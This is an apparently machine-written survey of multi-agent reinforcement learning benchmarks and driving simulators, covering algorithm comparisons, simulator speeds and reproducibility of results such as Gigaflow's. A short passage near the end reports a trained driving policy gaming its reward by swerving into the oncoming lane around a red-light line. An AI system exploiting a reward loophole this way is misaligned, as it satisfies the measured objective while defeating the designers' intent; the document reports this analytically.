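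The better algorithm changed with the environment. QMIX outscored MAPPO 31 to 19 in a chasing game called Tag, but MAPPO outscored QMIX 49 to 0.3 in a small warehouse with four robots. QMIX learns from the whole team's rewards, which are rare in the warehouse. Testing on only one of these tasks could have made either algorithm look far superior, depending on which one was chosen.

Broad comparisons also need a lot of computation. This one took 138,916 hours of processor time, or almost 16 years, not counting the search for good settings. Most researchers test much less broadly. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) notes that half of the 75 papers in Gorsane and colleagues' review used a single environment, and another 30% used two.

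### What the libraries fix

Several well-known projects are called benchmarks but leave the choice of tasks to the user. PettingZoo standardises only the interface, so two researchers who use it can pick different games.

Multi-agent MuJoCo, an environment in which agents share control of a robot, has become a usual test for continuous actions. Hanabi is a single card game with fixed rules, but it can serve as two different tests. The first pairs agents with familiar partners and is close to solved, since the PPO-based methods in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments averaged about 24 points out of 25. The second pairs them with strangers, to test whether they can work with conventions they did not learn in training. A score of 24 in self-play is little evidence that they can.

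Other projects mainly supply algorithms. Papoudakis and colleagues released EPyMARL alongside their comparison, and it includes all nine algorithms they tested. MARLlib combines a broad set of algorithms with cooperative, competitive and mixed environments. BenchMARL, a 2024 library, adds common settings and reporting tools. These bring it closer to an evaluation protocol, but users still decide which tasks to run.

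JaxMARL covers the most layers. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote popular environments and algorithms in JAX, a library that lets both run on a graphics processor. Its best-known part is SMAX, the remake of SMAC. With random actions on the 2s3z map, one copy of the original game ran 83 steps per second, while 10,000 parallel copies of SMAX together ran 2.7 million. The speedup for a single training run is smaller, at up to 31 times, because training also includes time for learning. Training many seeds together saves the most training time. On a simple task with moving particles, 1,024 QMIX runs finished in 198 seconds, while a single run in the older PyMARL library took 70 minutes.

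At these speeds, few groups can still cite limited computing power as a reason for using only three seeds. But speeding up a test may change it. Rutherford and colleagues checked their version of Hanabi against 10,000 recorded games and got identical results, so old and new scores are comparable. SMAX has different enemies and combat rules from SMAC, and the JAX version of multi-agent MuJoCo runs on a different physics engine, so scores on these two cannot be compared with scores on the originals.

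Even conclusions may not transfer from one benchmark to another. MAPPO clearly outperformed IPPO on SMAX, apparently because it could use the full state during training, but Ellis and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on SMACv2. The two comparisons also differ in their code and mix of scenarios, so they don't show which result is more typical.

| Project | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
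|---|---|---|
| PettingZoo | Interface, with a collection of environments | Which tasks to report, and how |
| Multi-agent MuJoCo | Environments | Which robots to use, how to divide their joints, protocol |
| Hanabi | One environment | Number of players, familiar partners or strangers |
| EPyMARL | Algorithm code | Tasks, although its authors' own comparison used a set of 25 |
| MARLlib | Algorithm code and access to many environments | Tasks and protocol |
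| BenchMARL | Algorithm code, common settings, reporting tools | Tasks |
| JaxMARL with SMAX | Environments, algorithm code, recommended minimal task sets | Whether anyone follows the recommendations |
| Melting Pot | Environments, partners and score | Training method and budget |

### Eleven algorithms away from the battlefield

By 2025, researchers had proposed many algorithms that did well on SMAC and on Google Research Football, a simulated football game. In both, a team plays against scripted opponents. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (AAMAS 2025), Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues asked how such algorithms would do on tasks without opponents.

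The study ran eleven algorithms on tasks including foraging, warehouse and kitchen tasks. In Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Pressure Plate, an agent has to stand on a plate to open the next room for the others. Three tasks from PettingZoo gave agents images instead of short lists of numbers. Every algorithm got the same number of training steps on a given task, and the results are averages over five seeds.

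The table shows six of the tasks and seven of the algorithms. Higher scores are better, including in Spread, where the scores are negative. MAA2C is similar to MAPPO but simpler, and QPLEX is similar to QMIX but more flexible. EMC and CDS build on QPLEX and encourage agents to explore. MAT-DEC uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | MAT-DEC | EMC | CDS |
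|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF, 7 agents on a 30×30 grid | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RWARE, tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.0 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 | −1,067 | −1,216 | −809 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,843 | −6,219 | −6,251 |
| Cooperative Pong, from images | 200 | 198 | 0 | 13 | 200 | 197 | 197 |
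| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0 | 87 | 287 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 187 |

Three of the newer methods, EMC, MASER and EOI, had done very well on SMAC or in football thanks to clever exploration. In this study they did worse than standard algorithms on most tasks, including some with rare rewards, where exploration should help most. MAA2C, one of the simplest methods tested, was among the most consistent performers, but so were QPLEX and CDS, which had done well on SMAC.

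Changing only the number of agents could greatly change the ranking. QPLEX had the best score of all eleven algorithms in Spread with four agents and the worst with eight. In the warehouse, MAPPO had led in Papoudakis and colleagues' comparison, but MAT-DEC, CDS and HAPPO beat it in the new study. However, the new study used harder warehouse tasks and a different set of algorithms, so the new ranking may reflect either change or both. The top places are also uncertain. MAT-DEC scored 27.9 with a margin of error of nearly 20, and it scored zero in a slightly larger warehouse. No algorithm found an effective policy on two tasks, a maze and the hardest of the kitchens.

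Papadopoulos and colleagues used the settings that each algorithm's inventors had recommended, or a library's defaults, and did not tune them for the new tasks. Some methods may have failed because their settings suited StarCraft. Such failures would still matter to anyone who wants to use the methods off the shelf, but they are weaker evidence against the ideas behind them. Papadopoulos and colleagues also gave every method the same number of training steps, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues had given on-policy methods ten times as many as the others, so the two studies tested different aspects of efficiency.

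Training times varied as much as scores. Warehouse runs took an average of 9 hours with MAA2C and 19 days with EMC. Papadopoulos and colleagues released their code as PyMARLzoo+, an extension of EPyMARL that works with all of PettingZoo's tasks.

### Is one suite the right goal?

MARL has plenty of suites, including cooperative battles, kitchens and warehouses, games with mixed motives, and tournaments. For a few years SMAC came close to being the standard for cooperative tasks, until the best methods won nearly every battle on its popular maps. Melting Pot has the best claim to being the standard for mixed motives. But researchers have not agreed on which tasks, budgets and partners a paper must include, and another library will not produce that agreement.

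A single suite for everything would probably be a mistake. Its overall score would depend on how many tasks of each kind its designers included, and QPLEX could finish near the top or the bottom depending on the number of agents. More careful averaging doesn't solve this, because different weightings can be valid and measure different things. Rutherford and colleagues averaged within each environment first, so that SMAX would not dominate just because it has more maps. As a result, each of the two particle tasks in their comparison counted four and a half times as much as each of the nine SMAX maps.

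If everyone used the same benchmark, researchers would also have a reason to train specifically for it. With several agents, that includes learning the habits of the official partner agents. The winning entry in the Melting Pot contest was hard-coded, which suggests how far entrants may go to fit a test.

Researchers working on language-model agents face a similar choice. *CUBE* (2026) counts more than 300 benchmarks for such agents, many of them little known because they are hard to set up. It proposes a common wrapper that lets any benchmark run on any platform, which makes broad testing easier but leaves the benchmarks as varied as before. PettingZoo did much the same for MARL, and researchers still chose different tasks.

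Authors who are free to choose any tasks can pick ones that flatter their methods, just as they could pick among SMAC's maps. A better compromise is a small compulsory set for each kind of question. Rutherford and colleagues propose four sets: SMAX, Hanabi and Overcooked for teams that train together; Hanabi and Overcooked for agents paired with unfamiliar partners; two simple matrix games on a grid for mixed motives; and robots controlled jointly by several agents for continuous actions. They call these sets minimal and admit that the last two each have only one difficult environment.

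Conference organisers could adopt such a list for cooperative teams now. Agreeing on one is harder when agents have mixed motives, because the list would also have to specify the partners and their proportions. In the merge game, that means choosing $p$, and people in cities with different driving habits could reasonably want different values.

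## Which driving simulators have been offered as a shared benchmark?

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues complained that driving research had no equivalent of MuJoCo or StarCraft II, and offered their own platform, SMARTS, to fill the gap. Researchers have since built other simulators around recordings of real traffic. Several research groups now train in the newest of these, PufferDrive, but their tests still mostly differ.

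### What existed in 2020

Zhou and colleagues reviewed thirty simulators. Many served other purposes, such as car design or racing. These five came closest to what they wanted:

| Simulator | Main purpose | What Zhou and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Testing a self-driving car in a realistic 3D world | Other cars mostly follow scripts or recordings |
| SUMO | Simulating traffic flow on road networks | Simple driver rules, unsuited to studying close interaction |
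| Flow | Reinforcement learning on top of SUMO or a similar simulator | Mainly for traffic management |
| highway-env | Small, hand-coded interactive scenarios | Few kinds of driver to choose from |
| BARK | Developing models of driver behaviour | No explicit support for multi-agent research |

The underlying difficulty was simulating realistic traffic that reacts to the car being tested. Companies mostly tested new software against recordings of real drivers, which are realistic but cannot react. If the new version brakes where the old one kept going, the recorded car behind it does not slow down. In interactive simulators the other cars react, but in 2020 most of them followed simple rules.

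Zhou and colleagues argued that poor interaction also causes trouble on real roads. Of the crashes involving self-driving cars in California in 2018, 57% were rear-end collisions and 29% were sideswipes. In all of these, another car hit the self-driving car, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the self-driving cars' excessive caution. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but establishing it would require comparing them with how often human drivers get hit in the same ways.

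### How SMARTS works

A driver in SMARTS can be anything from a short script to a complete self-driving system. Zhou and colleagues planned to collect drivers in an open library, the Social Agent Zoo. Researchers would train new drivers among those already in the zoo and then add them, so that the traffic became more skilful and varied with each round. Self-play alone might produce strange habits, so some drivers would have to come from real driving data or expert knowledge.

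Sophisticated drivers need a lot of computing power, which would be wasted on cars on an empty highway. SMARTS therefore uses SUMO for ordinary traffic and zoo drivers inside *bubbles*, regions that a researcher places around an interesting spot such as a double merge. When a car reaches the edge of a bubble, SMARTS starts a zoo driver's program, connects it to the car's simulated sensors, and gives it control of the car.

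Zhou and colleagues also proposed six levels of multi-agent learning, which they illustrated with the double merge:

| Level | How the driver learns | In the double merge |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Follows fixed rules that only engineers can change | No learning |
| M1 | Learns from experience, without coordinating with other learners | Anticipates how others will react to its moves |
| M2 | Also learns a model of other drivers | Judges from a car's recent driving whether it will yield |
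| M3 | Trains together with others but drives alone | Expects some of the others to leave a gap |
| M4 | Learns with a local group to reach an equilibrium | The two streams weave through each other smoothly |
| M5 | Learns how its actions affect traffic as a whole | Avoids forcing its way across if that would jam the highway |

M3 is another name for centralised training with decentralised execution. The levels describe how a driver was trained, which an observer cannot tell from its driving, and a higher level does not guarantee a better result. PPO drivers that learn independently would count as M1 and MADDPG drivers as M3, yet in the double merge with background traffic, PPO had a collision rate of 0.02 and MADDPG 0.17.

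SMARTS has eleven metrics in three groups. The performance metrics cover collisions, completed missions and robustness to changes in the scenario. The behaviour metrics include agility, smoothness and how often a car cuts in. The game-theoretic metrics measure how far drivers cooperate or compete, for example by how often they give way or overtake. They could help explain a score, since they should distinguish a car that completes every mission by forcing others to brake from one that negotiates. But Zhou and colleagues only proposed the game-theoretic metrics, and published results just for collisions, completed missions and four behavioural traits.

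### The SMARTS experiment and what came after

Zhou and colleagues trained seven algorithms on two-way traffic, the double merge and an unprotected junction where cars had to cross one another's paths. They tested each over ten episodes. At the junction with background traffic, the hardest test, PPO had a collision rate of 0.50 and MADDPG 0.30. They believe MADDPG did better because its drivers could learn from extra information about one another during training.

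The evidence for that is weak, because with only ten episodes the gap could easily be due to chance. MAAC, another method with centralised training, also did well (0.32). But two other methods that Zhou and colleagues put in the same category, MF-AC (0.62) and Networked Fitted-Q (0.75), did worse than PPO.

Some of the figures also look wrong. PPO completed 7% of its missions at the junction without background traffic and 45% with it, although Zhou and colleagues write that every algorithm scored higher without it. For CommNet in the double merge without background traffic, the collision rate is 0.70 in the main results and 0.46 in the appendix. The main table's collision and completion rates for CommNet match the appendix's figures for Networked Fitted-Q, so somebody may have copied the wrong row.

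The experiment also did not test SMARTS's most original features. All the background cars came from SUMO, so the learners never interacted with drivers from the zoo.

Three driving competitions had run on SMARTS by the time the paper appeared, with thousands of entries, and the NeurIPS conference hosted another, Driving SMARTS, in 2022. A competition fixes the tasks, traffic and scoring for all entrants, so these events came closer to a shared benchmark than the platform did by itself. They do not seem to have made SMARTS the usual test for research papers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) compares its benchmark with seven open-source driving simulators, and SMARTS is not among them. One omission is weak evidence of decline, but a similar comparison for robot control could not leave out MuJoCo.

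### Simulators that start from recorded traffic

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) contains traffic scenes that Waymo's self-driving cars recorded on public roads. Each scene lasts nine seconds and includes a map and the positions of nearby road users, recorded ten times a second. A simulator can start its cars where the real ones started and make each car's last recorded position its goal. Researchers then don't have to invent scenarios, and each goal should be reachable because a human driver reached it in time. A few goals are unreachable, though, because of errors in the map labels, such as when a car park's exit is labelled as a solid road edge.

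*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) uses these scenes to study how drivers coordinate when they cannot see everything. The two-dimensional simulator calculates which objects a driver can see in a 120-degree cone that reaches 80 metres, so a van can hide a smaller car behind it. Drivers can turn their heads to check a blind spot. The simulator lists the visible objects directly, which is much faster than rendering camera images and finding the cars in them.

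Nocturne was a benchmark as well as a simulator, because Vinitsky and colleagues published rules for it. A policy may use the first second of the recording as context and must reach its goal in the remaining eight, because without a time limit it could solve almost any scene by creeping forward. It must arrive within one metre of the goal, at about the recorded speed and heading. Training may be centralised, with any reward and any shared information, but in the test each driver acts only on what it can see.

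Vinitsky and colleagues excluded all scenes with traffic lights from the first version, because the recording car often could not see enough of the lights to work out which signal each driver faced. That left 134,453 of 487,004 scenes, mostly roundabouts, car parks, larger roads and junctions without signals. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, and the data never included cars that the recording car could not see.

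*Waymax* (2023) describes Waymo's simulator, which starts from the same dataset and runs on graphics processors and similar chips. The simulator is *differentiable*, so a program can calculate how a small change in steering would change the outcome and use that directly in training. It represents traffic as objects on a map, so it does not test whether a car can recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. It can control other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

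Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) built *GPUDrive* to be fast enough for algorithms that need billions of steps of practice. They report that it can run nearly thirty times as many scenes at once as Waymax. Its drivers can observe everything within a chosen radius, only what a laser scanner would detect, or only what a person could see. The first version had no proper lane map, which made it hard to reward a car for staying in the middle of its lane. GPUDrive came with trained drivers that reached 95% of their goals on 1,000 training scenes, though Kazemkhani and colleagues call them extremely aggressive.

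*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to GPUDrive, released in December 2025 by a team of ten that included two of GPUDrive's authors. PufferDrive adds large CARLA maps on which cars drive to one goal after another, a scenario editor, and built-in support for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which tests how realistically simulated road users behave. Version 2.0 had no traffic lights or overpasses. Its simplified physics can also produce impossible driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had to limit tyre grip because their cars took sharp bends faster than any real car could.

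Three other driving benchmarks each test something different, so a good score on one would reveal little about performance on the other two. MetaDrive generates new road layouts automatically, to test whether a policy can drive on roads it has never seen. TorchDriveEnv surrounds the learner with reactive simulated drivers that imitate people. IntersectionZoo tests whether cars can learn to save fuel at junctions with traffic lights, and whether a method that works at one junction also works at thousands of others.

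### What the speed figures mean

PufferDrive's developers compared three of the simulators on the same model of graphics card. They counted only steps taken by cars that were learning, and measured how long training took until cars reached 80% of their goals:

| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to 80% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | About 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | About 1.7 hours |
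| PufferDrive | 320,000 | About 4 minutes |

The 50,000 figure for GPUDrive comes from the table in the developers' post, but the post's text gives about 30,000. Both are far below the "1 million FPS" in the GPUDrive paper's title, a speed for simulation without learning. The training code that Kazemkhani and colleagues released with their paper processed about 30 million steps an hour, or roughly 8,300 a second, on a consumer graphics card.

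PufferDrive is 160 times as fast as Nocturne but reached 80% of goals 720 times sooner, because it also needed fewer steps. Multiplying speed by training time gives about 77 million steps for PufferDrive and about 346 million for Nocturne. The newer training code therefore seems to learn more from each step. The task may also have become easier, because Nocturne checks a car's speed and heading on arrival, while GPUDrive checks only its position.

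Speed also depends on hardware. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained in PufferDrive at about 46,000 steps per second on a less powerful graphics card. A run of 1.5 billion steps still took only nine hours, so they could repeat each experiment with four seeds. At Nocturne's speed, the same run would take more than eight days.

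### Why 99.8% does not show skill with strangers

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a small network in GPUDrive for a day on one graphics card, then tested it on 10,000 unseen WOMD scenes. On average, 99.81% of the cars in a scene reached their goals within nine seconds, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Earlier policies trained in Nocturne had reached about 80% of their goals.

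Excluding cars that started within two metres of their goals lowers the success rate to 99.40%. Cars could keep driving after a crash, so a car that collided could still count as having reached its goal. In 896 of the 10,000 scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal. The test had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

The test scenes were new to the policy, but the other drivers were copies of it, as in training, with up to 64 controlled cars in each scene. Two policies could each score 99.8% in this kind of test and their cars could still crash into each other, as with the two conventions in the merge game.

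In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how a self-play policy drives among other drivers. Their ordinary self-play policy had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% when the other road users replayed recorded human driving. Some of those crashes were unavoidable because the replayed drivers could not brake, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of cases. Training it to stay close to the habits in just 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the at-fault rate to 0.7%. Distelzweig and colleagues also found that self-play policies caused far more collisions in unfamiliar traffic.

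The policy also struggled with unusual goals. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues took 13 scenes in which every car had succeeded and moved the goals behind the cars. The success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. After 15 more minutes of training on those scenes, the cars reached every goal. This shows that the policy could learn a new task quickly, but not whether it could handle another unfamiliar one without more training.

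### Has PufferDrive become the common tool?

At least six papers from 2026 train driving policies in PufferDrive, and all but Sisask and colleagues' use WOMD scenes. The users include Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, and several universities. The six papers are not fully independent, because PufferDrive's developers co-wrote two of them and researchers at the University of Freiburg co-wrote three. Older simulators are also still in use. For example, *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) uses GPUDrive.

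A common tool seems to be forming, but the tests differ in almost every respect. Of the remaining two papers, *Comfort by Construction* (2026) compares ways of limiting harsh acceleration and steering, and *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is about learning from failed drives.

| Paper | Training | Test | Other cars in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues | 20 billion steps on WOMD | 10,000 new WOMD scenes | Copies, replayed humans or IDM |
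| Sisask and colleagues | 8 to 10 days on a map of Tartu, Estonia | CARLA routes, Waymax and their own scenarios | Depends on the test |
| *Comfort by Construction* | 2 billion steps on WOMD | 10,000 new WOMD scenes | Copies |
| Wei and colleagues | 100 billion steps, then 1 billion more on WOMD | Two sets of 1,000 new WOMD scenes | Eight kinds of traffic |
| Marvi and colleagues | 1.5 billion steps on WOMD | 10,000 new WOMD scenes, plus two other datasets | Copies on WOMD, replayed drivers on the others |

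Sisask and colleagues share little with the rest except the software. They want to drive a real car in Tartu, so they changed the map, the rewards, the physics and the length of an episode. On one set of CARLA routes their policies scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, had scored 93. Part of the gap came from different definitions of a red-light violation. Their training environment penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changed. They watched 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 84% were of this second kind.

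Three of the papers test on 10,000 new WOMD scenes, but their results may not be comparable. The collision rate for ordinary self-play was 1.0% in Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' test and 1.92% in Marvi and colleagues'. The first policy had trained for 13 times as many steps, and the two rates may not measure the same thing. Marvi and colleagues report that 99.64% of cars reached their goals and that 0.33% did so despite a collision. If every figure were a share of the same cars, at most 0.69% could have collided (that 0.33% plus the 0.36% that missed their goals), so the 1.92% must be a share of something else. The papers also treat crashes differently, as *Comfort by Construction* removes cars that collide, while the 2025 GPUDrive study lets them drive on.

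Wei and colleagues went further and reused a complete benchmark, BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues had released four months earlier with fixed scenes, several kinds of traffic and a scoring program. Wei and colleagues' method returns to a moment before a failure, tries again with a more cautious or aggressive driving style, and trains the policy on the attempts that work. It raised the score on the more interactive set of scenes from 58.5 to 66.6 out of 100. Nine other training methods, given the same starting policy and the same billion extra steps, changed the score by no more than half a point each.

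One of the nine was an adaptation of a method by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues. The original method greatly reduced at-fault collisions in their own test, but the adaptation scored only 58.7 on BehaviorBench. The two results are compatible because the original trained a policy from scratch for 20 billion steps, while the adaptation had one billion steps to improve a finished policy, and the BehaviorBench score also depends on comfort and lane position.

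Wei and colleagues' comparison is the clearest sign so far of a shared test for policies trained in PufferDrive. But reuse by one group is not enough to make the benchmark a standard, particularly when that group shares a university with the benchmark's creators. The traffic was also more familiar to the policies than it could have been, because in four of the eight kinds of traffic, the other cars ran on the same network that all ten methods had started from.

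## What do one-off simulations do to reproducibility?

Groups that train in the same driving simulator can at least run each other's tests. When only one group has the simulator, others must trust its results or build something similar. How much this matters depends on what they want to check, because people use "reproduce" to mean three different things.

### Rerun, rebuild or find it again

Researchers can check an experiment by *rerunning* the original code to see whether it gives the original numbers, *rebuilding* the experiment with new code written from the published description, or looking for the *same finding* in a different simulator. An experiment may pass one of these checks and fail another. A rerun can give the original numbers even if a programming error produced them, and a sound finding may appear in new simulators after the original code has stopped working.

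Reruns mostly fail because files are missing. An experiment can't start without its map or recorded traffic, so no outsider could rerun the 2016 double merge. Missing seeds cause a less obvious problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained Roach, an established learning method for the CARLA simulator, with five different seeds. Its driving score averaged 22 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Another run could easily score 10 or 35, and without the seed and score of each original run, an outsider who got such a score could not tell chance variation from a faulty installation.

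Attempts to rebuild an experiment can fail because of details that authors may consider too minor to print. Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's reward, which adds up terms for speed, position and direction, with a simpler one of their own that counts only progress along the route. When the algorithm learned from batches of 256 steps, Roach's reward scored 34 points and the simpler one scored 21. With batches of 1,024 steps, Roach's reward scored 2 and the simpler one scored 38. A group that copied both rewards exactly but chose a different batch size could therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

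The rule for ending an episode can matter more than the listed penalties. In the simple reward, a full route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1 point, but the collision also ends the episode. A car that crashes halfway therefore loses 1 point plus the 50 it could still have earned. If someone rebuilt the experiment with the same penalty but let cars keep driving after a crash, the reward would barely discourage crashes.

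Differences in physics and traffic make it hard to reproduce a finding in another simulator. *SceneFactory* (2026) points out that fast simulators such as GPUDrive and Waymax move cars with simplified formulas that don't model tyres or the physics of collisions. Simulators also differ in what a driver can see. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, objects block the view in Waymax, while drivers in PufferDrive see everything around them and never meet a pedestrian or cyclist. If cars in one simulator learned to creep forward at blind corners, researchers could not test that finding in PufferDrive, because it has no blind corners.

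Some findings do carry over between simulators. Jaeger and colleagues moved their method, with few changes, from CARLA to nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded drives in four cities. It scored about 91 out of 100 on nuPlan, the best result for a learned policy in their comparison. Cornelisse and colleagues report that they reproduced GPUDrive's results in PufferDrive, but this is a weaker test because PufferDrive was developed from GPUDrive.

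### Were driving papers really one-offs?

To test Zhou and colleagues' complaint about one-off simulations, someone would have to survey a sample of driving papers and record which simulator each one used, whether its code is public and whether it still runs. Gorsane and colleagues did a similar survey of papers on cooperative teams.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 200 publications and software projects and counts maintenance among the marks of a good benchmark. It contrasts SMARTS with "one-off works", repeating Zhou and colleagues' criticism without measuring how often it is true. Its table of simulators gives the date of each one's last update but not the number of papers that depended on it, so the share of driving papers that fit the criticism is unknown.

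Poor maintenance is a separate problem from being a one-off, since a shared platform can become outdated as quickly as a private one if nobody funds its upkeep. Flow was released in 2018 as a platform for many traffic tasks, but its last update was in August 2019, more than a year before Zhou and colleagues' paper. SUMO, which dates from 2001, was still receiving updates in July 2024.

Researchers keep building new simulators, though some now start from existing ones. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents Gigapixel, which extends PufferDrive so that policies can learn from images. Reusing code leaves fewer hidden differences between experiments, even when the task is new.

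### Gigaflow: strong results without a public simulator

Gigaflow shows how much outsiders can check from a paper alone. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, in which one network controls up to 150 road users on the same map. Each has its own destination, size and mix of rewards, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. The network was trained without human driving data. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, it drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving.

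Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. On CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, it scored 93 out of 100, against 90 for the best hand-designed driver. On Val14, a set of nuPlan scenes, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. In Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

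In Gigaflow itself, cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. As in the GPUDrive test, though, the cars met only copies of themselves. In this test, they were also set to drive cautiously, and the training noise was switched off.

Neither the paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues nor Apple's page about it mentions a release of the simulator or the trained weights, so outsiders seem unable to rerun the training or test the policy. By contrast, Kazemkhani and colleagues released code and trained drivers with GPUDrive. Computing power is not the main obstacle, because the whole training run would cost less than about $8,000 at the reported rate of under $5 per million kilometres.

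Rebuilding Gigaflow is more realistic, because the description is unusually thorough. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list the range of every reward weight, and name the exact version of Waymax that they used and the patch they added to it. They also ran rival CARLA drivers in their own setup and printed the results beside the published scores. But some gaps remain:

- **Stop signs.** The main text describes a penalty for running red lights or stop signs, while the appendix mentions only red lights.
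- **The Waymax score.** The researchers combined progress, collisions and leaving the road into one score and reported 99.16%. Their printed formula counts a scene as a failure only if the car both collides and leaves the road. Each happened in 0.43% of scenes, so the formula would give at least 99.57%. The reported score instead fits a count of scenes in which either happened.
- **Rare bugs.** As the cars improved, software errors came to dominate the remaining accidents. Some cars "left the road" through gaps between lanes less than a millimetre wide, which were errors in the map files. The team watched videos of accidents, fixed the code and retrained many times. Anyone who rebuilds the simulator will probably have to repeat much of that work.

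### What happened in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach in PufferDrive and modified PufferDrive to bring it closer to Gigaflow. But they changed other parts of the setup to suit their plans for a real car. They did not try to match Gigaflow's benchmark scores, so their low scores are not a failed replication.

The table compares two trained networks with Gigaflow on the Leaderboard 1.0 routes. One, Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's network but adds a memory, and the other is a Transformer. Lower infraction rates are better.

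| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Variants of eight CARLA maps | Tartu | Tartu |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Network weights | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Driving score | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Share of route completed | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| Penalty factor for infractions | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rate of collisions with vehicles | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
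| Rate of red-light violations | 0.01 | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Rate of stop-sign violations | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

CARLA scores each route by multiplying the share completed by the penalty factor. Infractions account for most of the gap between the Transformer and Gigaflow. The Transformer would have scored roughly $84 \times 0.95 \approx 80$ if it had matched only Gigaflow's penalty factor, but about $97 \times 0.41 \approx 40$ if it had matched only Gigaflow's completion rate. For Deep Sets, infractions and incomplete routes matter about equally.

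Most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues watched came from CARLA's stricter definition of the offence. The other 16% came from a loophole in the training environment, where a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and a car loses reward if it touches the line. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line.

Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow handled traffic lights in nearly the same way as they did, yet its policy hardly ever ran a red light in CARLA. Without Gigaflow's code, they could not compare the two versions line by line, and nobody outside the original team can easily tell whether the difference comes from the reward, the maps or the amount of training.

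The stop-sign violations occurred partly because Sisask and colleagues set no penalty for crossing a stop line, a choice that makes sense in Tartu. The city map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so they treated every stop or give-way line as a give-way line. They also mention Gigaflow's conflicting descriptions of the stop-line reward, but say that the signs were their main reason. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but not at the line, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

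The maps probably helped Gigaflow too, because its policy had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped partway through tight turns of a kind they may not have trained on. They also had trouble with vehicle dynamics, and made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration during training.

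Gigaflow's driving network is about five times as large as the Tartu networks. Gigaflow has six million weights in total, about ten times as many as they do, but half belong to a separate network that estimates future rewards during training and does not drive. The Tartu networks use most of the same weights for both driving and estimating rewards. In preliminary experiments, Sisask and colleagues found that size made little difference.

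Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the study how many points were lost because of each change. To find out, somebody would have to change one thing at a time, for example by training the same Transformer on CARLA's maps.

The study does show that self-play can teach some skills more reliably than others. Across the three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow, despite far less practice. But it did not learn to obey traffic rules consistently, and in Waymax it collided in 2.2% of scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow.

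Another simulator provides stronger support for Gigaflow's main finding. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, also trained policies by self-play without human demonstrations, and report that one policy led both Val14 and InterPlan, a harder nuPlan test with unusual situations. The broad claim that self-play alone can produce excellent benchmark scores no longer rests on one private simulator. But TerraZero uses real city maps and adds scripted road users, so its success does not show that Gigaflow's simpler world would be enough.

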